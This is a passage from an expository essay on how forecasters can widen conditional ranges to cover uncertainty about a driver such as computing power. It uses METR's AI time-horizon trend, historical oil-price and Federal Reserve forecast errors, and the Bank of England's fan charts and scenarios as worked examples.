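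The usual statistical error does not cover the difference between windows. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which implies 23-fold to 113-fold growth over two years. The results from the longer and the shorter window both fall outside that range. A forecaster who picks one window and reports only its statistical error therefore understates the uncertainty in the growth rate.

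The choice of tasks also changed the slope. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower figures for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

A correction in March 2026 had less effect on the slope. METR (2026) explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that a mistaken term in the calculation had flattened the curves relating each model's success rate to task length. Removing it cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. If the last point of a two-year trend falls by 20%, an 89-day doubling time lengthens to only about 92 days.

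The ceiling of the task suite is a harder problem. No task is longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, relying on estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the suite gives little evidence of where its abilities end. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that the model's estimated time horizon of 12 hours has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that the recent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the estimate to about seven hours. Since May 2026, METR's web page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The newest models strongly affect the slope of a trend fitted to a short window, and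 METR can measure them least well.

METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

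In a November 2026 LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler tested how far the trend's slope can be trusted by recalculating it with uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, although a systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam questions whether a benchmark's growth rate, even if sound, applies to real work. He adjusts OpenAI's data on its internal research tasks and estimates that the company's models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. He also finds that this task length grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

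Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor may be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the difficulty of a task for AI hardly rises with human completion time between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models crossed this easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 had one of about 40. This may explain part of the steep slope since 2024, but it can't explain all of it. METR puts the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later in 2025, at 320. Between those two models, the horizon doubled every four months or a little under, entirely above the easy stretch.

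### When the trend itself breaks

The speed of single processors is a classic example of a trend break in computing. Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second, rose 38-fold in Intel's fastest desktop chips between 1994 and 2004, from 100 megahertz to 3.8 gigahertz. Smaller transistors had allowed lower voltages, which helped control heat as speeds rose. By the mid-2000s voltages could not go much lower, so manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead of making one run faster. In 2014 Intel's fastest desktop chips still ran at about 4 gigahertz. Single processors kept improving because they did more work per step, but they improved more slowly.

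A forecaster who extended the 1994–2004 trend for ten years would have predicted about 144 gigahertz, 36 times too high. If she had used Farmer and Lafond's method, and clock speeds were as erratic as transistor prices (*K* = 0.24 in natural logarithms), the outcome would have been about two and a half standard deviations below her forecast, even with the carry-over between years. That is outside a 95% range that already allowed for shocks and an error in the growth rate. Watching the number of transistors per chip would not have warned her, because that number kept growing. This one well-known case shows how far off a forecast can be when a trend ends, but not how often trends end.

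A simple way to include breaks is to assume the trend has a fixed chance of ending each year. If that chance is 10%, the trend lasts *t* years with probability 0.9ᵗ, which is 59% for five years and 35% for ten. The analyst with the 2030 forecast gave computing power a 60% chance of staying on trend for four years, which is equivalent to about a 12% chance of the trend ending each year.

Suppose a driver grows fourfold a year until its trend ends and twofold a year afterwards. If the trend lasts for *N* of the next ten years, total growth is 4ᴺ × 2¹⁰⁻ᴺ, or 2¹⁰⁺ᴺ. With a 10% chance each year that the trend ends, the possible outcomes are as follows.

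| Fast years before the break | Probability | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All ten (no break) | 35% | 1,050,000-fold |
| 7 to 9 | 13% | 131,000-fold to 524,000-fold |
| 4 to 6 | 18% | 16,000-fold to 66,000-fold |
| 1 to 3 | 24% | 2,000-fold to 8,000-fold |
| None | 10% | 1,000-fold |

The distribution has a spike at the top and a long tail below it. The assumed path of uninterrupted fourfold growth is both the most likely single outcome and the highest possible one, at 16 times the middle outcome of about 66,000-fold. A symmetric range would misrepresent this shape. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation on a logarithmic scale gives a 90% range from about 800-fold to 4.4 million-fold, but neither limit is possible in the model.

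Lengthening the forecast from five years to ten multiplies the variance of this distribution by 4.3. The same change doubles the variance from shocks and quadruples the variance from an error in the growth rate. The variance can grow even faster if the growth rate keeps changing. A shift in the growth rate affects the level in every later year, so a shift with *k* years left in the forecast moves the final level by *k* times its size. If the rate shifts by a random amount every year, with variance *q*, then over a forecast of τ years their combined effect on the final level has variance *q*(1² + 2² + … + τ²), or about *q*τ³/3 for long forecasts.

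The 10% yearly chance that the trend ends is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 5%, the trend has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, and at 20% it has an 11% chance. Keeping the yearly chance constant is also a simplification, because a trend approaching a physical or financial limit becomes more likely to end each year.

Breaks can also speed a trend up. METR examined internal data at Anthropic in 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the resulting report of 5 November. Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but called that estimate very uncertain. It also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make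 the later period look more like a break than it was. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano trace much of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs.

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006) estimate the chance and size of future breaks from past ones in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*. Their method divides a record into periods with different parameters and treats each period's parameters as a draw from one common distribution. It uses the lengths of past periods to estimate how likely the current one is to end. If the current period ends, the model draws new parameters from the common distribution. The forecast averages over the possible numbers and dates of future breaks, weighting each by its probability, so the current parameters count for less in longer forecasts. Data from before the last break remain useful because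 they show what the next period might be like.

In the working-paper version, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) applied the method to the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. They found six breaks between 1947 and 1997, then used the data up to the end of 1997 to forecast each month of the next five years. The method's root mean squared error, a measure of the typical miss, was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole record without breaks. Fitting a model to only the most recent five years barely helped, with an error of 2.00. Interest rates fell sharply in 2001 and 2002, and in about two thirds of those months the actual rate was in the top or bottom 5% of the forecast distribution if new breaks were ruled out, but never if they were allowed for.

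All 60 monthly forecasts start from the same date and cover the same fall in interest rates, so they are closer to one test than to 60. The method also needs a record with several breaks. The Treasury bill series had six in fifty years, but METR's series of time horizons goes back only to 2019, and analysts still disagree about whether it contains any. Anyone forecasting from METR's series has to estimate the chance and size of the next break from other technologies or from expert judgment.

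## Methods for widening the range

A forecaster who wants a full range has to include uncertainty about the driver. She can simulate the driver's future from a probability distribution, combine several scenarios weighted by their probabilities, or set the width of her range from the errors of past forecasts. The first two methods require a judgment about how the driver might behave. The third avoids this but needs a long record of past forecasts.

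### Simulating the driver's path

Simulation replaces the driver's one assumed path with thousands of possible ones. The forecaster needs a probability distribution for the driver's path, a model that links the driver to the outcome, and an estimate of how much outcomes scatter around the model's predictions.

1. Draw a complete path for the driver, from the first year of the forecast to the last. If there are several drivers that tend to move together, draw them together.
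2. Draw the model's parameters, such as the outcome's sensitivity to the driver, from the values that the data allow.
3. Calculate the centre of the forecast for that path and those parameters.
4. Add a random draw from the chance scatter and record the outcome.
5. Repeat the first four steps many times, for example 10,000.
6. Sort the outcomes. The 5th and 95th percentiles are the limits of a 90% range.

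A conditional range is what comes out when the first step returns the same path every time.

Suppose the analyst with the 2030 forecast uses this procedure with the following hypothetical inputs.

- At the end of 2026, AI systems have a time horizon of 14 hours.
- The long-run growth rate of computing power is 0.60 orders of magnitude a year, or fourfold, with a standard deviation of 0.15. One standard deviation either side runs from 2.8-fold to 5.6-fold.
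- Growth in any one year fluctuates around the long-run rate with a standard deviation of 0.10.
- Each order of magnitude of computing power adds 0.86 orders of magnitude to the time horizon. To keep the example short, she treats this figure as known.
- The chance scatter has a standard deviation of 0.42, as in her original range.

Four of her draws might look like this, with everything except the last column in orders of magnitude.

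| Long-run rate per year | Sum of four yearly fluctuations | Total growth in computing power | Chance scatter | Time horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | +0.04 | 2.88 | −0.20 | 16 months |
| 0.48 | −0.05 | 1.87 | +0.35 | 7.6 months |
| 0.63 | −0.17 | 2.35 | −0.61 | 2.2 months |
| 0.35 | +0.11 | 1.51 | −0.08 | 1.4 months |

In the top row, four years of growth at 0.71 orders of magnitude a year, plus 0.04 for fluctuations, make 2.88 orders of magnitude, or about 760-fold growth. Multiplying 2.88 by 0.86 gives 2.48 orders of magnitude, which raises the time horizon from 14 hours to about 4,200. The scatter then lowers it to about 2,650 hours, or 16 months of full-time work.

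With enough draws, the 90% range settles at about three working weeks to 11 years. Her conditional range of two months to four years contains only about 69% of the simulated outcomes.

The analyst draws the long-run rate once per path and applies it to all four years. If she drew a new rate each year, slow and fast years would partly cancel out. Averaging four independent draws halves their standard deviation, so her range would shrink to about six weeks to six years, as if she were twice as sure of the long-run rate. Over 16 years, the standard deviation would fall to a quarter. But real slowdowns tend to last, since a chip factory that isn't built in 2027 produces nothing in 2028 either. Drawing each year's level, rather than its rate, independently can even produce impossible paths, such as one where cumulative production falls.

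This example is simple enough that the variance formula gives the same answer without simulation. Simulation is needed when the distribution is lopsided or the model isn't a straight line. To include trend breaks, for instance, the analyst only has to change the first step so that the growth rate has a 12% chance each year of halving for the rest of the path.

Central banks use simulation to draw fan charts, which show a forecast with bands around it that widen over time. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017), in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, describe how staff at the US Federal Reserve repeatedly run a model of the economy with random shocks like those of the past. The method can produce a whole distribution for any year and account for limits, such as the floor under interest rates. But its results are specific to the model. Economists designed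 and estimated the model with hindsight, which tends to make the method understate uncertainty, but the model also leaves out things that real forecasters know, which tends to make it overstate uncertainty. Reifschneider and Tulip report that in at least some cases the simulated errors are reasonably close in size to actual past errors.

The analyst has no firm basis for the standard deviation of 0.15 in the driver's distribution, and her result depends heavily on it. If she halves it, her range runs from about six weeks to six years. If she doubles it, the range runs from about three working days to nearly 60 years. She should publish the results for several values to show this. Keeping the path fixed doesn't avoid the guess, because it sets the standard deviation to zero, the one value she knows is wrong. Her guess is also more likely to be too small than too large. Reifschneider and Tulip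 cite psychological studies which find that people regularly underestimate uncertainty, often by a lot, even when they are experts or have been warned about the bias.

A range as wide as three weeks to 11 years can still help people make decisions, because many decisions depend on the chance that the outcome passes some level, and the simulation gives that chance directly. In the example, the chance of a time horizon longer than five years is about 12%, four times the 3% it would be if computing power were certain to follow the assumed path. That difference would matter to someone preparing for very capable systems.

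### Mixing scenarios by their probabilities

Sometimes a forecaster can't write down a distribution for the driver but can describe a few distinct scenarios, such as a ban on chip exports or a collapse in investment. She needs a probability for each scenario and a forecast distribution within it. To combine them, she picks a scenario at random according to the probabilities, draws an outcome from its distribution, and repeats until she has enough outcomes to estimate percentiles.

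A forecaster combining scenarios should pool their outcomes rather than average the limits of their ranges. If one scenario gives a range of 0 to 10 and another, equally likely, gives 20 to 30, averaging the limits gives 10 to 20, a range that is unlikely under both scenarios.

The ten oil-price models that Chatfield described come from a good test of this method. In 1980, the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices from 1981 to 2020. They ran each of the ten models under 12 scenarios with different assumptions about supply, demand and economic growth. They called one the reference scenario and described it as a plausible median case. In their summary report, they warned readers not to treat it as a forecast, but concentrated on it anyway, and concluded that the main uncertainty was how fast prices would rise.

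Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, reconstructed what a reader would have inferred about the 1986 oil price from ten models. Under the reference scenario, the models gave an average of about $39 a barrel, and their disagreement implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies invested $500 billion in the early 1980s based on forecasts like these.

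He then gave each scenario a probability based on how many departures from the reference scenario it combined, and weighted the ten models equally. The Forum had not estimated how far the price might differ from a given model's forecast in a given scenario, so he assumed a standard deviation of 25% of the forecast. He then drew 100,000 prices. The table shows his inputs for the scenarios that matter most. The last column, calculated from his rounded averages, shows each scenario's contribution to the variance between scenarios.

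| Scenario | Average price | Standard deviation across models | Probability | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | $39 | $8 | 32% | 16 |
| Optimistic | $29 | $5 | 4% | 12 |
| High oil price | $59 | $12 | 8% | 13 |
| Drop in OPEC production | $82 | $44 | 4% | 52 |
| Drop in OPEC production, and demand that responds little to price | $121 | $67 | 4% | 225 |
| Seven others | $33 to $54 | $7 to $22 | 48% | 38 |

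The total variance was 895. Differences between scenarios accounted for 354 (about 40%), differences between models within a scenario for 363 (about 40%), and scatter around the individual forecasts for 178 (about 20%). A reader who looked only at the reference scenario would have seen part of the disagreement between models and none of the variance from the other two sources.

The 20% share for scatter follows from Draper's assumption of 25%. He also tried values from 5% to 30%, which would give shares from about 1% to 26%. The 40% share for scenarios is also fragile, because the $121 scenario accounts for nearly two thirds of it despite a probability of only 4%. Draper found qualitatively similar results with two other sets of probabilities, but both still gave this scenario at least 3%.

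Mixing the scenarios widened the 90% range to $20–$92, which still did not include the actual price of $13. Draper says that $13 was unlikely but by no means out of the question, which seems generous, since it was slightly below the 1st percentile of about $14. Most of the extra width was at the high end, because the extreme scenarios all involved high prices. Draper points out that one of the non-reference scenarios was rather like what happened, but no scenario had an average price below $29. The mixture was still a large improvement, since it moved the lower limit from $27 to $20 and would have prompted investors to hedge more.

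A mixture of scenarios can't cover a future that nobody listed. Draper considers reserving some probability for "other", citing the 1973 OPEC embargo as an event that few would have listed several years earlier, but concludes that there is no general answer to how much to reserve or where to put it. The probabilities of the listed scenarios are also judgments, although a forecaster with enough data can test them. He suggests pretending that various past dates are the present, forecasting from each, and adjusting the probabilities until the ranges contain about the right share of outcomes.

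### Taking the width from past errors

A forecaster with a long record of forecasts can set a range without modeling the outside trend. She groups her past errors by how far ahead she was forecasting and calculates the typical error for each group. She then places a band of that width around a new forecast made equally far ahead. The method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones.

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has published such error sizes alongside its projections since late 2007. It needs other people's forecasts to calculate them because its own projections, which now extend roughly four years ahead, for many years extended at most a year and a half. Reifschneider and Tulip describe how the Committee averages the errors of six sources: its own members, the Federal Reserve Board's staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the president's administration,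 and two surveys of mostly private forecasters. Each year's averages cover the previous 20 years. The table gives the errors for 1996 to 2015, in percentage points, for forecasts made in the third quarter. Each figure is a root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared miss.

| | Same year | Next year | Two years ahead | Three years ahead | Standard deviation of actual values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
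| GDP growth | 1.26 | 1.96 | 2.05 | 2.10 | 1.8 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.31 | 1.14 | 1.63 | 1.96 | 1.8 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.0 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 0.54 | 1.69 | 2.21 | 2.63 | 2.2 |

If the forecasts are unbiased and their errors are normally distributed, a band of one root-mean-square error on either side of the forecast should contain about 70% of outcomes. For example, when the Committee expects 5% unemployment three years ahead, an error of about 2 percentage points gives a band from about 3% to 7%.

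Reifschneider and Tulip checked whether the past errors fit this rule. They simulated 10,000 artificial histories in which, as in reality, errors carried over from year to year and forecasters tended to miss together. For most variables and forecast lengths, the actual share of errors inside the band was compatible with 68%. They caution that the test could easily miss a real problem. The six sources' errors have correlations of roughly 0.85 to 0.98, so they add less information than six independent sources would, and 20 years contain only five separate four-year periods.

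The choice of years makes a large difference. Forecast errors shrank in the mid-1980s and grew again after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Reifschneider and Tulip find that uncertainty about interest rates and real activity, meaning growth and employment, is now considerably greater than before the crisis, but uncertainty about inflation has changed little. Using a 20-year window that includes the crisis amounts to assuming that one such crisis happens every 20 years. A single year can also matter a lot. If the typical error is 1.5 points in 19 of the years and 6 points in the other, that one year raises the root mean squared error from 1.5 to 2.0, and the figure drops back when the year leaves the window. The Committee therefore asks its members whether they consider current uncertainty higher or lower than the historical average, and publishes their answers with the figures.

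Energy projections allow a direct comparison between ranges based on past errors and ranges based on scenarios. The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook* has a reference case, which assumes current laws and regulations, and alternative scenarios without probabilities. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) tested four ways of putting a distribution around the reference case for 18 quantities, including oil prices and electricity sales. They set the initial widths from errors up to 2002 and tested the results on the outlooks of 2003 to 2014. On average, the range from the lowest to the highest scenario contained only 14% of the actual values. The scenarios were never meant as a probability range, but a reader could easily mistake them for one.

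Kaack and colleagues scored each method with a measure that rewards narrow distributions but penalises those that put their probability far from the outcome. A normal curve with the standard deviation of past errors scored best for nine of the 18 quantities and clearly beat the scenarios for almost all of them. The exact historical distribution of errors, including its average, scored best for only two. Past forecasts had often been too high or too low on average, but that bias usually didn't continue, so correcting for it made most forecasts worse.

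In *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, Lee and Scholtes (2013) prove that ranges based on past errors contain the right share of outcomes in the long run, even if the forecasting model is wrong, provided the data are stationary. Data are stationary if their statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, so a forecaster has to remove any steady trend first, for instance by working with yearly changes. She must also calculate the past errors from forecasts that each use the same length of data. If she used all the data available at each date, later forecasts would use longer records than earlier ones, and their errors would not be comparable.

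In one of their simulations, Lee and Scholtes gave a forecasting model a bias as large as the standard deviation of its chance errors. The model's standard 80% range contained 59% of outcomes one step ahead. The range based on past errors contained 79%, because its centre was shifted by the average past error. This result seems to differ from the finding on energy because the theory requires a constant bias, which the simulation had and the energy projections did not.

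For forecasts of up to ten steps, Lee and Scholtes recommend at least 120 observations, which would take 120 years to collect with yearly data. Kaack and colleagues had about 30 years of outlooks, and the errors were probably not stationary. Their range still did better than the scenarios, but the scenario range contained only 14% of outcomes, so doing better doesn't show that the new range has the right width.

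Even with enough data, these ranges are right only on average. Their width doesn't adjust to current conditions, so they can be too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones. Lee and Scholtes consider this the main limitation of these ranges.

### Counting the driver twice

Adding an allowance for the driver is usually a mistake when the range's width comes from past forecast errors. The forecasters did not know the future values of their drivers either, so their errors already include the effect of guessing them wrong. The errors also include any tendency for wrong guesses to offset other errors, as happened with the Wharton forecasts.

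Suppose a model's own scatter has a standard deviation of 3 and the driver contributes an independent error with a standard deviation of 4. The errors of past forecasts will then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. A forecaster who adds the driver to that figure counts it twice and gets √(5² + 4²) = 6.4, which is 28% too wide.

Recorded forecast errors include the effects of policy departing from the assumed path, even when nobody expected policy to follow that path. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that current tax and spending policies continue, the administration assumes that its own proposals become law, and the Federal Reserve's staff have traditionally used a neutral assumption about interest rates. Errors in the *Annual Energy Outlook* likewise include the effects of changes in law after publication.

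Widening the range to allow for uncertainty about the driver is right when the past errors come from a test that used the driver's true values, as in the hindcasts of Lafond and colleagues. The forecaster therefore has to find out which driver values the old forecasts used.

A record of past forecast errors reflects only what happened during the years it covers. If a driver's trend never broke in those years, the errors contain no allowance for a break, and adding one would not count anything twice. The forecaster would have to add only the effect of the break, because the record already reflects ordinary fluctuations.

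### When a driver forecast does more harm than good

All of this assumes that the driver belongs in the forecast. In 1983, the economist Richard Ashley showed that a poor enough forecast of the driver makes the forecast of the outcome worse than leaving the driver out. In the straight-line case, the reason is easy to see. If the forecast of the driver has a mean squared error of *M*, the error in the outcome has a variance of

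σ² + *b*²*M*

If the forecaster uses the driver's long-run average instead of a forecast of the driver, the driver's own variance replaces *M*. Including the driver forecast therefore makes the outcome forecast worse whenever *M* is larger than that variance. This is true however strongly the driver affects the outcome, and a larger *b* increases the harm.

The Federal Reserve's figures suggest that this is common. For all four variables in the table above, the typical error three years ahead is larger than the standard deviation of the actual values. For the Treasury bill rate, the typical error is 2.63 and the standard deviation is 2.2, so using these forecasts as a model's driver would add about 43% more error variance than using the average rate. Forecasts made for the following year, with a typical error of 1.69, would still help. The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters,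 who could not have known the average for 1996 to 2015 in advance.

Computing power grows too steadily for its average level to be useful, so the alternative is to extrapolate the outcome from its own past. Such simple methods can be hard to beat. Kaack and colleagues found that assuming no change at all was more accurate than the official reference case for ten of their 18 quantities, although they note that several trends had recently flattened, which favoured that assumption. In tests by Lafond and colleagues, even knowing the true path of production improved cost forecasts only slightly, so a forecaster who has to guess production could easily lose that advantage.

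Widening the range doesn't correct a badly placed centre. The forecaster can reduce the error by moving her driver forecast towards the historical average growth rate, and she should move it further the less accurate such forecasts have been. She should also compare her result with an extrapolation that uses no driver. A driver may still be worth including to show what would happen if it changed, which an extrapolation can't do.

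### Fields with few past forecasts

Forecasters can't yet base ranges for AI capabilities on past errors, because few forecasts are old enough to score. METR's time horizon data start in 2019 and cover only one complete four-year period and part of another.

Simulation is the best method here because it needs no record of forecasts and makes every assumption visible. It can also include the useful parts of the other methods. If the forecaster can name an event that would change the driver's course, such as an export ban, she can add it as a branch with its own probability. She can estimate the size of ordinary shocks and growth-rate errors from data on other technologies, such as those in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts. These figures may not suit computing power, but they are better evidence than a number she makes up.

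Kaack and colleagues also tested a method for short forecasting records, and it can serve as a check on the simulated paths. It sets the width of the range from the quantity's own past variability. For a forecast four years ahead, the forecaster takes the standard deviation of all the four-year changes in the historical data. This method ranked first for three of the 18 energy quantities and second for eight. It needs a reasonably long series of actual values, which exists for chip prices and semiconductor production but not yet for time horizons. If the simulated paths for such a driver vary much less than its past four-year changes did, the forecaster needs a good reason to expect it to be steadier in the future.

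## Keeping the condition and stating it

If readers control the driver themselves or disagree about its future, a conditional range with a clearly stated condition can serve them better than a full range.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to cap the computing power that developers may use to train AI systems, and asks the analyst what those systems will be able to do at the end of 2030. The government needs one range with the cap and another without it. If she put a 30% chance on the cap and combined the two ranges, the result would not show what to expect under either choice. The 30% would also be a guess about a decision her readers are about to make.

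Readers who don't control the driver may still know more about it than the forecaster does. A chip maker, for example, has seen its own order book. A full range contains the forecaster's view of computing power, and the chip maker can't replace that view with its own.

### Recovering an overall probability

To combine a conditional forecast with a view about the driver, a reader needs three numbers. Suppose the analyst gives an event an 80% chance if the trend in computing power holds and a 30% chance if it fails. A reader who thinks the trend has a 60% chance of holding gets an overall probability of

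0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

Readers with other views of the trend can use the same two conditional figures.

| Reader's probability that the trend holds | Overall probability of the event |
|---|---|
| 90% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 45% |

If authors publish only the 80%, a reader who accepts that figure and gives the trend a 60% chance of continuing can conclude only that the overall probability is between 48% and 88%. It is 48% if the event can't happen without the trend and 88% if the event is certain to happen without it. If the forecasts are ranges instead of single probabilities, the reader needs the whole distribution for each case and has to combine the distributions, weighting each by the probability of its case.

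### Hard and soft conditions

A condition can fix the driver's exact path or only keep it within limits. Waggoner and Zha (1998), in *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models*, call an exact path a *hard condition* and a band of paths a *soft condition*, and they developed methods for calculating ranges under both. The methods are for models that predict several economic series together from their joint past. The driver is one of those series, so the model also produces its own forecast of the driver.

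Suppose a model predicts an interest rate of 4% and inflation of 3% for next year, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The errors in the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.6, because central banks tend to raise interest rates when inflation is high.

Under the hard condition that the interest rate will be exactly 5%, one standard deviation above the forecast, expected inflation rises by 0.6 points to 3.6%. The standard deviation of inflation falls to √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 points, because the interest rate carries information about inflation.

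For a soft condition, such as an interest rate between 4.5% and 5.5%, the forecaster can simulate many pairs of interest and inflation rates from the original forecast and discard those with an interest rate outside the band. In the remaining pairs, inflation averages about 3.55% with a standard deviation of 0.82 points, almost the same as under the hard condition. She keeps about 24% of the pairs, and that share is the model's probability that the condition holds. A hard condition gives no such figure because the chance of any exact path is practically zero.

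In the example, assuming a higher interest rate raised the inflation forecast, although higher interest rates are supposed to lower inflation. This happened because the calculation estimates what to expect if we see a rate of 5%, and a high rate is a sign that inflation has probably been strong. A central bank that wants to know what would happen if it chose 5% for some other reason needs a different calculation, one that changes only its own decision. Waggoner and Zha's methods allow this too, but the result then depends on assumptions about cause and effect that the data alone can't settle. Similarly, if growth in computing power slows because AI systems have disappointed investors, the slowdown is a sign of weak progress as well as a cause of it, whereas a slowdown due to a government cap would be only a cause.

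Estimated parameters complicate hard conditions further, because the condition is itself evidence about the parameters. Values that make the assumed path very unlikely should count for less. Waggoner and Zha show that a forecaster therefore gets the wrong distribution by drawing parameter values that fit the past and then, for each draw, simulating futures that meet the condition. Their procedure instead simulates a future that meets the condition, draws new parameter values as if that future were part of the historical record, and repeats both steps thousands of times.

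They tried the methods on a difficult period, forecasting the US economy for 1981–84 with data up to the end of 1980. The model had six monthly series, and they gave it the actual average interest rate for each of the four years. Even with this condition correct, the forecasts missed inflation and unemployment by a wide margin in every year when the parameters were fixed at their best estimates. Once the ranges allowed for error in the parameters, most of the actual figures fell inside or close to the 68% bands.

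A soft condition that kept interest rates within two percentage points of their actual yearly averages gave similar results, with slightly wider bands. Only about 60,000 of 400,000 simulated futures met this condition, so the model had given interest rates about a 15% chance of staying that close to what actually happened.

The analyst with the 2030 forecast can soften her condition in the same way. The table uses the inputs from her earlier simulation.

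| Condition on computing power | Probability of the condition | 90% range for the time horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Grows exactly fourfold a year | Practically zero | Two months to four years |
| Grows between threefold and fivefold a year on average | 52% | Six weeks to four and a half years |
| None | – | Three weeks to 11 years |

Moving from the exact path to the band widens the range only a little, and it gives her a condition that could come true and has a probability she can report. Of the four simulated futures listed earlier, only the third, with growth of 2.35 orders of magnitude, meets that condition.

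### The Bank of England's fan charts

Conditions become awkward when the forecaster controls the driver. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets Bank Rate, the UK's main interest rate, and also publishes forecasts of inflation and growth that depend on it. According to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*, the Bank traditionally published the most likely path for inflation and growth if interest rates followed the path implied by financial markets, and another if they stayed constant. It drew a fan chart around each path.

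Neither interest-rate path was the Committee's own plan, so readers learned to infer its views from the inflation forecast. If the forecast had inflation below the 2% target after two or three years, they concluded that the Committee thought the market's path was too high. In *Central reservations*, a speech he gave as a member of the Committee, Alan Taylor (2026) says that this sometimes led it to adjust the forecast by judgment to send the right signal. He adds that the market's path has been a very poor predictor of interest rates for at least 20 years. Part of the reason is that it includes a risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk.

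In 2023 the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, made 12 recommendations, and the Bank promised to act on all of them. He recommended abolishing the fan charts because they have "weak conceptual foundations" and "receive little attention from the public" (quoted by MNI). According to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*, he also advised the Bank to give less prominence to the forecast based on the market's path for interest rates and to be very clear about where it disagreed with that path. He did not recommend that the Bank publish its own path.

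Bernanke recommended using scenarios more. He argued that they would help the public understand the reasons for the Committee's choices, the risks to its forecast, and how well its plans would work if it had misjudged the economy. But in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses edited by Aikman and Barwell, Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price warned that guidance on Bank Rate based on scenarios might raise UK risk premia.

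Bernanke criticises the charts' foundations and their readership, but a chart with both faults can still give sound probabilities. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, compared the fans with actual outcomes and found the inflation fans relatively well calibrated, meaning outcomes fell within the bands about as often as they should. The fans for economic growth did less well. A statistical method that estimates the percentiles directly beat the fans in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes. Taylor also defends the charts, arguing that uncertainty remains even if the Bank stops charting it.

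The Bank of England has kept its fan charts so far. In *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) announced that the Bank would continue to publish them "for now", with widths based on past forecast errors. The Monetary Policy Committee would no longer skew a fan to show that it considered one side riskier, and would instead describe such judgments in words.

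The April edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) has three scenarios with different paths for energy prices instead of a central projection, because conflict in the Middle East had made those prices so uncertain. Inflation peaks at a little over 3.5% in Scenarios A and B and at more than 6% in Scenario C. The central projection is back in the November edition (2026), alongside two scenarios, one in which energy prices rise sharply again and one in which demand weakens. The table gives inflation in the fourth quarter of each year.

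| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central projection | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Adverse inflation scenario | 5.5% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Weaker demand scenario | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Bank Rate assumed in all three | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.7% |

All three projections use the same market path for Bank Rate, although the Bank's illustrative policy rules imply clearly higher rates in the adverse scenario. Inflation of 5.5% is therefore what the Bank would expect if energy prices surged and the Committee kept to the path that markets had implied before the surge. The figure is probably too high as a forecast of inflation in a surge, because the Committee would be likely to respond with higher rates.

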